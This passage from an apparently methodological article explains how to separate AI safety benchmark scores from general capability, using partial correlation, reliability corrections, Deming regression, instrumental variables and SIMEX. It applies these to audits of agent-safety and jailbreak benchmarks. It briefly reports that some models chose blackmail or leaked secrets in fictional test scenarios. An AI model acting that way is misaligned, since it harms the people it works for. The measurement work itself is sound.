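No model pool contains enough models of exactly equal capability, so researchers make the adjustment statistically. They fit one line that predicts the safety score from the capability score, and another that predicts the outcome from the capability score. Each model then has two residuals, the amounts by which its safety score and its outcome differ from these predictions. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is the partial correlation. It also follows from the three ordinary correlations between the safety score (s), the outcome (o) and the capability score (c):

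partial correlation = (r(s,o) − r(s,c) × r(o,c)) / √((1 − r(s,c)²) × (1 − r(o,c)²))

The product r(s,c) × r(o,c) is the correlation that the safety score and the outcome would have if only the capability score connected them. Subtracting it from their observed correlation leaves the part that the capability score doesn't account for.

The squared partial correlation is also the share of the outcome variance left unexplained by the capability score that the safety score does explain. Testing whether the partial correlation is zero is therefore the same as testing for incremental validity, as Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*.

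### What a noisy control leaves behind

Suppose a safety score contains only capability and noise. Its correlation with true capability is a, and the outcome's correlation with true capability is b. If the safety score and the outcome are related only through true capability, their correlation is ab, and adjusting for true capability would reduce it to zero.

Researchers adjust for a capability score with reliability R instead. By the attenuation formula, noise multiplies each of that score's correlations by √R, so the product in the numerator is R × ab and not ab. The subtraction is too small, and the result is

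false partial correlation = (1 − R) × ab / √((1 − Ra²) × (1 − Rb²))

With a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and R = 0.80, this gives a partial correlation of 0.144/0.414, or 0.35. The safety score appears to predict the outcome beyond capability, although it contains only capability and noise. With R = 0.95, the false partial correlation is 0.12.

Adjusting for more capability benchmarks reduces the false partial correlation, because their combined score is more reliable. The earlier estimates for Ren and colleagues' benchmarks imply a reliability of 0.675 for one benchmark, 0.81 for two and 0.96 for all 12. In the example, the false partial correlation would be 0.46 after adjusting for one benchmark, 0.34 for two and 0.10 for 12.

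Noise in the safety score or the outcome cannot produce a false finding like this on its own, because with a perfect capability score the numerator would still be zero. Zoh and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to put more resources into measuring the nuisance variable than the variable of interest. For a safety benchmark, that could mean running more capability tests before writing more safety questions.

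Even in this example, adding the safety score does improve prediction. The capability score, with a reliability of 0.80, explains 51% of the variance in the outcome, and the two scores together explain 57%, because the safety test is in effect a second measurement of capability. Someone who only wants the best forecast can use the safety score, although another capability test might have helped just as much. But the improvement doesn't show that the safety benchmark measures a separate trait.

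*One Capability or Many?* gives a related warning about capability tests. It compares predicting a model's score on benchmarks of economically useful work from one general factor with predicting it from three factors. In the analysis that predicted best, using three factors instead of one lowered the squared error by 0.037, with score variance scaled to 1. However, the economic benchmarks did not form their own factor, and three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better.

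### Why more models make the false finding more significant

Adding models here gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. The table shows the approximate chance that the false partial correlations of 0.35 and 0.12 are significant at the 5% level. With a perfect control, the chance would be 5% in every row.

| Independent models | Capability reliability 0.80 | Capability reliability 0.95 |
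|---|---|---|
| 26 | 40% | 9% |
| 100 | 94% | 22% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 67% |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and nothing else connects them. In one simulation of 120 days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a partial correlation of 0.33. The false association was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

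The problem is smaller when the variables are less closely connected or the control is more reliable. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false-positive rate of 7%, just above the intended 5%, for 30 observations, correlations of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8. With 3,000 observations and correlations of 0.3, the rate was 16% at a reliability of 0.8 and 48% at 0.4. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that, in neural networks that learn from images, adjusting for a noisy variable removed only part of the bias, and the rest stayed the same as the training sample grew.

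This problem also occurs in real data. Westfall and Yarkoni reanalysed 604 people's answers to two personality questionnaires that each measure extraversion. In ordinary regressions, the two extraversion scores seemed to contribute separately to predicting many of 60 kinds of behaviour. When the analysis allowed for noise, they almost never did. Similarly, a safety score and a capability score that both help to predict an outcome may be two noisy measures of one trait.

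Adjusting for noise in the capability score requires more observations. In a simulation where the predictor and the control overlapped heavily, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 four times out of five took about 80 observations when the control was measured perfectly, about 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and about 1,200 when its reliability was 0.4. Studies of agent safety usually have about 20 models.

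If the control becomes more reliable and the predictor does not change, the false partial correlation falls steadily. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most common at moderate reliabilities, roughly between 0.3 and 0.7, which seems to imply that a very poor control is better than a mediocre one. Zoh and colleagues traced this result to a simplification in which the predictor and the control always had the same reliability. A less reliable control therefore came with a less reliable predictor, which made any association harder to detect.

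### When noise in the control hides an association

Measurement error can strengthen an association as well as weaken it, though many researchers believe it can only weaken one. In *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) list this belief among 12 common errors and give an extreme counterexample. As a control variable gets noisier, it comes to resemble random numbers, and nobody would expect adjusting for random numbers to remove a bias. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* likewise concludes that errors in a control can bias an estimate in either direction.

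The direction depends on two terms. With a and b again for the correlations with true capability, the numerator of the observed partial correlation is

(r(s,o) − ab) + (1 − R) × ab

The first term is the association that would remain after adjusting for true capability, and the second is leftover capability. Leftover capability exaggerates the association when the two terms have the same sign and hides part of it when they have opposite signs. A noisy control also removes less variance from the safety score and the outcome, which makes the denominator larger and pulls every partial correlation towards zero.

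The examples below all use an outcome whose correlation with capability is 0.8 and a capability score with a reliability of 0.80.

| Safety score's correlation with true capability | Partial correlation, perfect control | Partial correlation, noisy control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

In the third row, the unadjusted correlation between the safety score and the outcome is +0.24. Adjusting for capability measured without error would change it to −0.30. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* discusses such reversals. A noisy capability score can hide most of the reversed association. This could happen with a benchmark on which capable models do well, if models that score higher than their capability would suggest go on to behave worse.

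### How reliable the control has to be

A short calculation shows whether leftover capability could account for a whole finding. Setting the first term of the numerator to zero and solving for the reliability gives

break-even reliability = r(s,c) × r(o,c) / r(s,o)

All three correlations are observed values. If the capability score's reliability is above this value, some association remains after perfect adjustment. Otherwise, the true partial correlation is zero or has the opposite sign.

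This helps with the first section's puzzle about the 11 models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained to please simulated users. Among those models, harmful exploitation correlated at −0.87 with the sycophancy score and +0.90 with capability. If sycophancy and capability correlate at −0.67 among them, as they did in the full pool of 26, the break-even reliability is 0.67 × 0.90 / 0.87, or 0.69. The capability score's reliability is probably about 0.96, so the sycophancy score would predict something that capability does not. But if the correlation among the 11 is −0.93, the break-even reliability is 0.96, and leftover capability could fully explain the sycophancy score's correlation with exploitation. Publishing the correlation for the 11 models would do much to settle this, though the margin of error would still be wide with so few models.

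Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, build such a margin into the calculation. They work out how large a false effect to expect and test whether the observed effect is significantly larger, using an equation similar to Kahneman's (1965) for partial correlations. In their simulations with 100 observations, reliabilities of 0.8 and correlations of 0.85 with the true control, the usual test gave a false positive 52% of the time and theirs 4%. Their test also missed more real effects. To have an 80% chance of detection, a standardised effect had to be 0.64 with their test, compared with 0.12 with the usual one.

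### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues applied partial correlation to four agent-safety benchmarks. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers. The models act as agents in InjecAgent (300 cases with hidden instructions), AgentHarm (44 harmful tasks) and AgentDojo. In R-Judge, they label 571 records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, which is too few to support any conclusion.

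For the capability score, they averaged each model's standardised results on 500 MMLU questions and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA. They then chose three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks. The first was success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The second was how often a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was the result on the jailbreak test from the previous section, with 50 forbidden requests under each of three jailbreak prompts.

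In their unadjusted results, the scoring rule largely determines whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five can tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. Both scores come from the same answers, and their split-half reliabilities are 0.96 and 0.99, so noise from the choice of records cannot explain the gap.

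The chance selection of models is a bigger concern. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

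The table gives the main results. All scores run so that higher is better or safer, and the partial correlations use ranks.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

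### AgentHarm and jailbreaks

Leftover capability can hardly explain the 0.72. Capability has a correlation of only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, so even a perfect measure of capability could not predict jailbreak resistance much better. AgentHarm is also only weakly related to capability, with a rank correlation of about 0.12 with GPQA accuracy across the 18 models in the published table. The break-even reliability is 0.12 × 0.08 / 0.72, or about 0.01, so the capability score would have to be almost pure noise for leftover capability to explain the 0.72.

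The correlation of 0.08 between the capability score and jailbreak resistance is uncertain. It was 0.34 in a larger pool of 41 models, which Wang and colleagues did not test on AgentHarm. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.81, a pure capability test could reach a correlation of 0.38 with jailbreak resistance in that pool, still only about half of 0.72.

A more plausible alternative is that some models score as safe because they lack skill as agents. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the pool, has the best AgentHarm score. But when Wang and colleagues replaced this score with the share of requests each model refused, the partial correlation was still 0.67. They also checked whether models that did well on AgentHarm simply refuse a lot, and found that doing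 well was unrelated to refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous (−0.01, from 17 models).

Two models had no usable AgentHarm result. Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for them, and the partial correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But with the least favourable scores, an interval based on resampling developers ran from −0.22 to 0.90. The finding probably holds, but it is less surprising than it sounds, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. It is good evidence that AgentHarm measures this tendency, but little evidence about other kinds of safety.

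### The missing link with task success

None of the safety scores in the table had a significant partial correlation with task success, but this does not rule out an association. With 18 models, a partial correlation has to be about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of being detected, and the interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to 0.23.

Noise in the outcome weakens the test further. Each model attempted the 40 tasks only once, so nobody can estimate the reliability of the results from repeated runs. If it is 0.70, noise accounts for 30% of the variance in task success. Capability accounts for another 36%, which leaves 34%. To reach a partial correlation of 0.62, a safety score unrelated to capability would have to explain 25 of those 34 percentage points, which is equivalent to a partial correlation of 0.85 with true task success. The study could therefore reliably detect only an extremely strong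 association.

Wang and colleagues also caution that "anchor error can attenuate partials", where the anchors are the two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Whether that error matters depends on what the capability score is meant to measure. The average of the two tests is a very precise measure of the knowledge they cover, since split-half reliability was 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA. But its reliability as a measure of general capability might be only 0.81, the earlier estimate for two benchmarks.

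At 0.81, the caution is right for AgentHarm. Its association with task success is negative, but the link through capability is slightly positive, so any capability differences the adjustment fails to remove make the negative association look weaker. Given the correlation of 0.12 with GPQA, a perfect adjustment would change the association from −0.23 to about −0.27.

For R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, the error has the opposite effect and inflates the association. Its partial correlation with task success was +0.19. If its correlation with the combined capability score is 0.65, which is plausible given its correlations of 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA, a perfect adjustment would reduce 0.19 to about 0.05. Neither correction changes a conclusion here, because both associations were already too small to detect. With several hundred models,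 though, 0.19 would be significant, and researchers might well mistake it for incremental validity.

Even a precise control can leave out something important. Yu and colleagues warn against assuming that a variable captures a whole concept just because it is a common proxy. InjecAgent and τ²-bench both require tool use, but MMLU and GPQA do not. Many models gave invalid output on InjecAgent, and the audit's main score ignores those cases. Counting them as successful attacks, which penalises models that cannot use the tools properly, raises the partial correlation with task success from 0.16 to 0.30. Counting them as safe lowers it to 0.09. Some of this association therefore probably reflects skill with tools, which adding more exam questions to the control would not remove.

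### Blackmail, leaks and differences between developers

Avoiding blackmail and leaks is the noisiest of the outcomes whose consistency Wang and colleagues could estimate. Results for the blackmail and leak scenarios agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.70 after the Spearman–Brown correction. If all the disagreement is noise, correcting for it raises R-Judge specificity's partial correlation from 0.37 to about 0.47. However, the result depends on the scoring rule and the pool of models. Balanced accuracy, computed from the same answers, gives 0.04, and adding five models lowered the figure for specificity to 0.23.

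The link between capability and this outcome also weakened in the larger pool, from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40. The interval for the change includes zero, so the link may not differ between the two pools.

The differences between developers are easier to separate from noise. At nearly the same capability score, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The standard error of a single model's result was at most 5 points, so the limited number of decisions cannot explain a gap of 80 points. Within developers, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks had no consistent direction. It was +0.71 for Anthropic's five models and −1.00 for Mistral's four, although four models would fall into exactly reverse order by chance one time in 24.

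Noise in the capability score cannot account for the developer differences either. In the larger pool, the score explained about 12% of the variance in jailbreak resistance. If its reliability is 0.81, true capability explains about 14%. Capability would then still explain roughly 3% of the variation that remains after adjusting for the score, far less than the 57% that developers accounted for. The developer differences could come from safety training, some ability that exams do not measure, or another difference in how the companies build their models. The audit was not designed to distinguish between these causes.

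## Errors-in-variables regression

A partial correlation gives one number for a whole pool of models. Researchers who want a number for each model usually fit a line that predicts the safety score from the capability score. They then treat each model's residual as its "safety beyond capability".

A similar practice appeared earlier in image recognition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) fits a line that predicts a standard classifier's accuracy on an altered test set from its accuracy on the original one. A classifier's height above the line is its "effective robustness". *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) applies the same method to leading language models. It predicts GPQA scores from SWE-bench Verified scores and uses the residuals to compare releases within and between companies.

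Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such adjustments. Early work on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work returned to metrics that rise with it. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. The adjustment also has a statistical weakness, because ordinary regression treats the capability score as free of noise.

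### How noise changes the line

The slope of an ordinary regression line is

slope = cov(safety score, capability score) / variance of capability score

Noise in the safety score does not, on average, change the covariance between the two scores or the variance of the capability score, so it leaves the slope unbiased. For the four invented models from the first section, the noisy safety scores rise by 8 points per unit of capability, just as the true scores do. But capability explains only 80% of the variance in the noisy scores, compared with 100% in the true ones, and the residuals of −2, +6, −6 and +2 are entirely noise. Model B looks 6 points safer than its capability predicts, although its true score lies on the line.

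Noise in the capability score enlarges the denominator:

observed slope = true slope × capability reliability

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) describes measurement error in the capability score as stretching the data horizontally with no matching vertical stretch. The fitted slope is therefore too shallow, even if the safety score is measured without error.

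A line that is too shallow takes away too little for capability. If a model's true capability is c above the mean, its residual contains, on average,

(1 − capability reliability) × true slope × c

If the capability score has a reliability of 0.8, a model one standard deviation more capable than average gets a residual of 0.2 times the true slope. The adjusted safety score therefore still rises with capability, or falls with it on benchmarks where safety falls with capability, such as sycophancy. The capability score that Ren and colleagues used has a reliability of about 0.96, so the regression loses only 4% of the slope. For the average of MMLU and GPQA that Wang and colleagues used, the loss could be 19%.

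Measurement error in the capability score can leave the residuals correlated with true capability, which nobody observes. Researchers cannot detect this by checking whether the residuals correlate with the measured score, because ordinary regression makes that correlation exactly zero.

Even with the correct slope, subtracting the effect of capability can remove too much. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied the scores of reward models and similar graders after subtracting the part predicted by surface features such as length. In a test on computer code, they changed only the comments and checked correctness by running the programs. The subtraction reduced the effect of formatting by about 0.12 and barely changed the grader's preference for correct code. With ordinary question-answering data, agreement with human labels improved on a chosen subset but fell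 over the full set. Similarly, if capability makes models more truthful, subtracting its effect removes some real truthfulness.

### Why the scores alone cannot determine the slope

Let V be the variance of true capability, u the variance of the noise in the capability score, and β the true slope. Let v be the variance of everything else in the safety score, both noise and distinct variance. Then

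variance of capability score = V + u

covariance = βV

variance of safety score = β²V + v

These are three equations with four unknowns. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the means, variances and covariance describe the data completely, so the data contain no other information that could determine the slope. Testing a thousand more models would only give more precise estimates of the same three numbers.

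The equations give bounds because neither u nor v can be negative. If the capability score has no noise, ordinary regression gives the correct slope. If v is zero, the correct slope is the reciprocal of the slope from regressing capability on safety. With both scores standardised and an observed correlation of r, the slope therefore lies between r and 1/r. For a correlation of 0.6, the range is 0.60 to 1.67. The upper end would require a capability reliability of only 0.36 and a safety score with neither noise nor distinct variance. If the capability reliability is known to be at least 0.8, the maximum falls to 0.75.

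Across the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues published scores, the correlation between balanced accuracy on R-Judge and the developers' own GPQA figures is 0.61. The slope therefore lies between 0.44 and 1.18 points of balanced accuracy per GPQA point. OpenAI's o3-mini, which has the highest GPQA score, is 5 points below the shallower line and 26 below the steeper one.

If true capability has a skewed distribution, the data contain more information. With x and s for a model's distances from the mean capability and safety scores, a moment correction gives

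slope = average of (x × s²) / average of (x² × s)

The noise averages out, leaving β² times the skewness term in the numerator and β times the same term in the denominator. This works only if the errors are independent of capability and the skew is substantial. The 26 capability scores that Ren and colleagues published have a skewness of −0.50, but only −0.15 without the smallest Qwen model, so an estimate from them would depend largely on that model.

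### Dividing by a known reliability

An example with eight hypothetical models illustrates how the main remedies work. Their true safety scores follow a line that passes through 70 at a true capability of 50 and rises 2 points per unit of capability, with a scatter of 4 points either way.

| Model | True capability | Capability score 1 | Capability score 2 | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 43 | 47 | 54 |
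| B | 44 | 45 | 43 | 62 |
| C | 48 | 47 | 45 | 70 |
| D | 48 | 49 | 49 | 62 |
| E | 52 | 49 | 53 | 78 |
| F | 52 | 55 | 49 | 70 |
| G | 56 | 53 | 55 | 78 |
| H | 56 | 59 | 59 | 86 |

Each capability score has a variance of 25, of which 20 comes from true capability, so its reliability is 0.8. The safety score has a variance of 96 and a covariance of 40 with either capability score. The errors are exactly uncorrelated with one another and with capability, which would not happen in a real pool this small.

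Ordinary regression on score 1 gives a slope of 40/25, or 1.6. The two most capable models, G and H, then have an average residual of +2.4, and the two least capable have one of −2.4, although the true averages are all zero. The simplest remedy is

corrected slope = observed slope / capability reliability

which gives 1.6/0.8 = 2.0, the true slope.

This needs an estimate of reliability for the same pool of models. If two capability scores have independent errors of equal size, *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) gives a short formula:

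reliability = 1 − variance of the difference between the scores / (2 × variance of one score)

The differences between the two scores have a variance of 10, so the formula gives 1 − 10/50, or 0.8.

Division by the overall reliability is no longer enough when the regression includes other predictors, such as release date. Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, explain that the slope then shrinks by

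unexplained true variance / (unexplained true variance + noise variance)

where "unexplained" means the part of true capability that the other predictors do not account for. If release date accounts for three-quarters of true capability in the example, 5 of the 20 units of true variance remain. The noise variance is still 5, so the slope shrinks by half. Dividing by 0.8 would correct only a small part of that.

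A corrected slope also doesn't give the correct residual for every model. Model H's safety score is 4 points above the true line, but its capability score is 3 points too high, so its residual is +1.6 with the ordinary slope and −2 with the corrected one. The corrected slope removes the average advantage of capable models, but it adds more of the noise in each capability score to the residual. The ordinary residual is still the right one for comparing a model with others that have the same *observed* capability score. To rank individual models at equal true capability, researchers need a more precise capability score.

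### Deming regression

Deming regression fits a line while allowing for errors in both directions. It requires the ratio δ of the error variance in the safety score to the error variance in the capability score. With D for the variance of the safety score minus δ times the variance of the capability score, and c for the covariance,

slope = (D + √(D² + 4δc²)) / (2c)

In the example, the scatter in safety has a variance of 16 and the capability noise has a variance of 5, so δ is 16/5 = 3.2. Then D is 96 − 80 = 16, and the slope is (16 + 144)/80 = 2.0.

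δ has to account for all the scatter around the line, including distinct variance, but rerunning the safety benchmark measures only the noise. If half the scatter in the example were real differences between models, reruns would give a δ of 1.6, and the slope would be 2.15. With no rerun noise, the method gives the reverse regression's slope of 2.4. Using a ratio from reruns therefore assumes that the safety benchmark has no distinct variance, which is the point in dispute.

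This error is large in the scores for 18 models. The choice of questions alone gives GPQA scores a standard error of about 3.3 points and R-Judge balanced accuracy a standard error of about 2 points. Deming regression with the ratio implied by these errors produces a slope of 0.80. That slope would be right only if the noise in GPQA had a standard deviation of about 9 points, nearly three times the actual 3.3. Dividing the ordinary least-squares slope by GPQA's reliability of 0.94, which accounts for the same question noise, gives 0.46.

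A researcher might instead treat GPQA as one imperfect measure of general capability. If its reliability for that purpose is 0.675, as estimated earlier for a single benchmark, the slope is 0.65. Deming regression is better suited to comparing two instruments that measure the same thing, such as two laboratory methods for measuring one chemical.

### Instrumental variables

An instrument is a third variable that helps to separate true capability from noise. It has to meet three conditions:

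- It is related to true capability.
- It is unrelated to the noise in the capability score.
- It is related to the safety score only through true capability.

The estimate is

slope = cov(safety score, instrument) / cov(capability score, instrument)

With capability score 2 as the instrument for score 1, the example gives 40/20, or 2.0. The instrument can be noisy, like score 2, as long as its noise is independent.

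*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* used this method in a study of wages. Two Claude models scored occupations on a cognitive trait, and each set of scores served as the instrument for the other. The estimated effect on wages rose from 0.080 to 0.100. The paper presents this increase as confirmation that the method works, but its reliability estimate of 0.88 implies an increase to only 0.091. The method requires the two sets of scores to be related and their errors to be unrelated. The scores were very closely related, but that is no evidence that their errors were unrelated, and two models from one company may well misjudge the same occupations.

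#### A second capability score

A second score from separate benchmarks easily meets the first condition. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and finds a correlation of 0.934 across 53 models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the Epoch index and another benchmark index across 118 model versions. Swapping one index for the other changed one of the paper's main estimates by only about 3%.

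The condition about noise is harder to meet because two indices that share benchmarks also share those benchmarks' errors, so the instrument corrects too little. Ren and colleagues' 12 benchmarks could be split into two scores of six, as long as similar tests with the same kind of error went into the same score.

Chatbot Arena has separate questions and a different format, but it may fail the last condition. Users might vote against models that refuse requests. A cautious model would then get a lower Arena rating and a higher score on a refusal benchmark for a reason other than capability. A held-out set of ordinary capability benchmarks is probably the better instrument, even though its errors are less independent.

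#### Training compute

Compute looks promising because it counts the operations used in training, so a lucky set of test questions cannot change it. Ren and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.965 between compute and capability among base models.

Compute is a valid instrument for capability only if it affects safety scores through capability alone, but developers with more compute may also do more safety training. Suppose the true slope is 0.5 and compute correlates at 0.95 with the capability score, all in standardised units. If extra safety training adds 0.2 to the covariance between compute and safety, the estimated slope is 0.5 + 0.2/0.95, or 0.71. Testing more models would not reduce this error.

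*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes a similar problem with the Epoch index, which varies with release date, training on human feedback and each company's alignment practices. Compute probably does too.

The published correlations give some evidence that compute is not a valid instrument. A valid instrument would give a slope at least as steep as ordinary regression does, because removing noise can only steepen the slope. On three jailbreak tests, Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.31, −0.43 and −0.28 with capability but only −0.15, −0.23 and −0.09 with compute. If compute and capability correlate at about 0.95 among the chat models too, using compute as an instrument would give slopes only 34% to 55% as steep as those from ordinary regression.

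Extra safety training by developers with more compute would produce this pattern, because it would partly offset the decline in safety as capability rises. But only 21 of the 26 models had compute estimates, so the difference could also come from the missing models or from chance. TruthfulQA correlates at 0.81 with capability and 0.83 with compute, so it shows no such warning sign. Compute could still be invalid there, since safety training could also steepen a positive slope.

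### Scores without a natural unit

Capability scores usually have no natural unit, so researchers standardise them to a standard deviation of 1. Jerzak and Jessee show that this changes the correction, because the observed score's standard deviation includes noise. One standard deviation of observed capability is therefore a larger step than one of true capability, and the slope per standard deviation shrinks only by a factor of the square root of the reliability.

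In the eight-model example, the standard deviation is 5 units for observed capability and 4.47 for true capability. The true slope is 2 × 4.47 = 8.94 safety points per standard deviation of true capability. Using the standardised observed score, ordinary regression gives 8, which is too low, and instrumental-variable regression gives 10, which is too high. Dividing 8 by √0.8, or multiplying 10 by √0.8, gives the true slope.

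Researchers need a slope of 8.94 to report how much safety changes with one standard deviation of true capability. To calculate residuals from the observed standardised scores, they need a slope of 10, because the true slope is 2 points per unit and the observed standard deviation is 5 units.

When a score has several parts, Jerzak and Jessee divide the parts into two halves and use the correlation between the halves as the reliability. They correct the slope for each half, average the two corrected slopes, and take the median of these averages over many possible divisions. This method assumes the halves have independent errors of about equal size.

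They tried this on a survey of 3,059 Americans, using four questions about political knowledge to predict how strongly people felt a duty to vote. The ordinary slope was 0.419, the corrected one 0.620 and the unadjusted instrumental estimate 1.143. A model that estimated everything together gave 0.668, close to the corrected value. The correction was large because four questions measure knowledge poorly. It would hardly matter for estimates of US senators' ideology, where two sets, each based on many votes, had a correlation of 0.99. Ren and colleagues' capability score is closer in reliability to the senators' estimates than to the four-question measure.

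The study also warns against the method of composition, which repeatedly draws plausible values for each unit's score from the uncertainty around it, runs the regression on each set of draws, and combines the slopes. In the survey, this gave a slope of 0.200, less than half the uncorrected one, because the draws add noise to scores that are already noisy and so flatten the line further. Propagating the uncertainty in a capability index this way would make capable models look even safer for their capability.

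### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, adds noise deliberately to learn what removing it would do:

1. Estimate the variance of the noise in the capability score.
2. Add simulated noise with, say, one and two times that variance, and refit the line many times at each level.
3. Plot the average slope against the amount of added noise and fit a curve.
4. Extend the curve back to −1 times the noise variance, where the score would have no noise.

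In the eight-model example, the slope is 1.60 with no added noise, and on average about 1.33 with one extra dose of noise and 1.14 with two. A quadratic curve through these points gives a slope of 1.94 at −1 doses, which corresponds to no measurement error. This is close to the true slope of 2.0.

SIMEX's weak point is its extrapolation curve. With a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the same kind of curve would recover only 75% of the true slope. Like division, SIMEX also requires the size of the noise as an input. Its advantage is that it works when there is no simple correction formula, as with curved relationships between capability and safety.

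*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) used SIMEX in a study of what makes interview answers useful, in which language models judged some of the answers' features. The researchers set the amount of added noise according to how reliable those judgments were. A few features lost statistical significance, but an answer's relevance to the research question remained by far the best predictor.

### Noise that differs between models

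Benchmarks rarely measure all models with equal precision. Wang and colleagues' InjecAgent scores are based on 116 valid outputs for Llama-3.1-8B and 300 for o3-mini, which gives standard errors of about 4.3 and 1.9 points. Unequal noise in a safety score makes the slope's usual margin of error unreliable, though it does not bias the slope itself. Models with the noisiest scores are also more likely to rank at the top or bottom by residual.

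When the amount of noise in the capability score varies between models, dividing the slope by reliability still works, for the same reason that disattenuation does, but Deming regression's single ratio of error variances no longer fits every model. This moment correction fails if the amount of noise rises or falls with capability, because the noise then no longer averages out of the denominator.

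Errors that vary systematically with true capability are more serious. For example, weak models score about 25% by guessing on a test with four answer options, so the test hides differences among them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that systematic errors in language models' measurements can bias a slope in any direction and even reverse its sign. The corrections above are not designed for systematic errors.

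### Are 26 models enough?

With 26 models, an observed standardised slope of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.94. Dividing by a reliability of 0.8 raises the estimate to 0.75 and widens the interval to between 0.33 and 1.17. This correction removes a bias of 0.15 but increases the standard error from 0.16 to 0.20. The typical error from bias and chance combined is 0.22 without the correction and 0.20 with it, so correcting helps little. With 200 models, the typical error would be 0.16 without the correction and 0.07 with it. These figures treat the reliability as known.

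Instrumental-variable estimates are even less stable when the instrument is only loosely related to the capability score, because their denominator can come close to zero. A common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic for this relationship should be at least 10, which with 26 models means a correlation of at least 0.54. Compute and a second capability score should meet this threshold easily in a varied pool of models, but might not among models of similar strength.

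In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), such a pool showed a consistent direction for an effect but left its size uncertain. The paper used 28 or 29 models to test how the benefit of step-by-step reasoning changes with capability, often measuring the two variables with different prompt wordings so that they would not share the same chance errors. The slope was shallower with one baseline than with another in all 18 versions of the analysis, but the interval for the difference excluded zero in only five.

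A narrow range of scores makes the regression line hard to fit well. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) measured the robustness of 24 image models whose ordinary accuracy ranged only from 82.5% to 89.3%. Robustness had a correlation of +0.978 with how far training had progressed when it was defined as the ratio of accuracy on altered images to ordinary accuracy, but between −0.56 and −0.85 when it was defined as the residual from a fitted line. Because the accuracy range is so narrow, the study treats the residual version only as a sensitivity check.

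In a small pool, the most useful check is often to recalculate the residuals with every slope that the bounds allow. Among the 18 models with R-Judge scores, DeepSeek-V3 stays between 4 and 12 points above the line at every slope from 0.44 to 1.18, and Llama-3.1-70B stays between 11 and 13 points below it. Gemini 2.5 Flash goes from slightly above the line to 14 points below, so whether it appears safer than its capability predicts depends on how noisy GPQA is.

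## Errors that safety and capability scores share

Disattenuation and errors-in-variables regression both assume that the error in a model's safety score is unrelated to the error in its capability scores. If a shared source of error pushes both scores up or down together, the safety benchmark can look less distinct from capability than it is.

With shared errors, the attenuation formula needs a second term:

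observed correlation = true correlation × √(safety reliability × capability reliability) + error correlation × √((1 − safety reliability) × (1 − capability reliability))

The error correlation is the correlation, across models, between the errors in the two scores. Saccenti and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for biological measurements.

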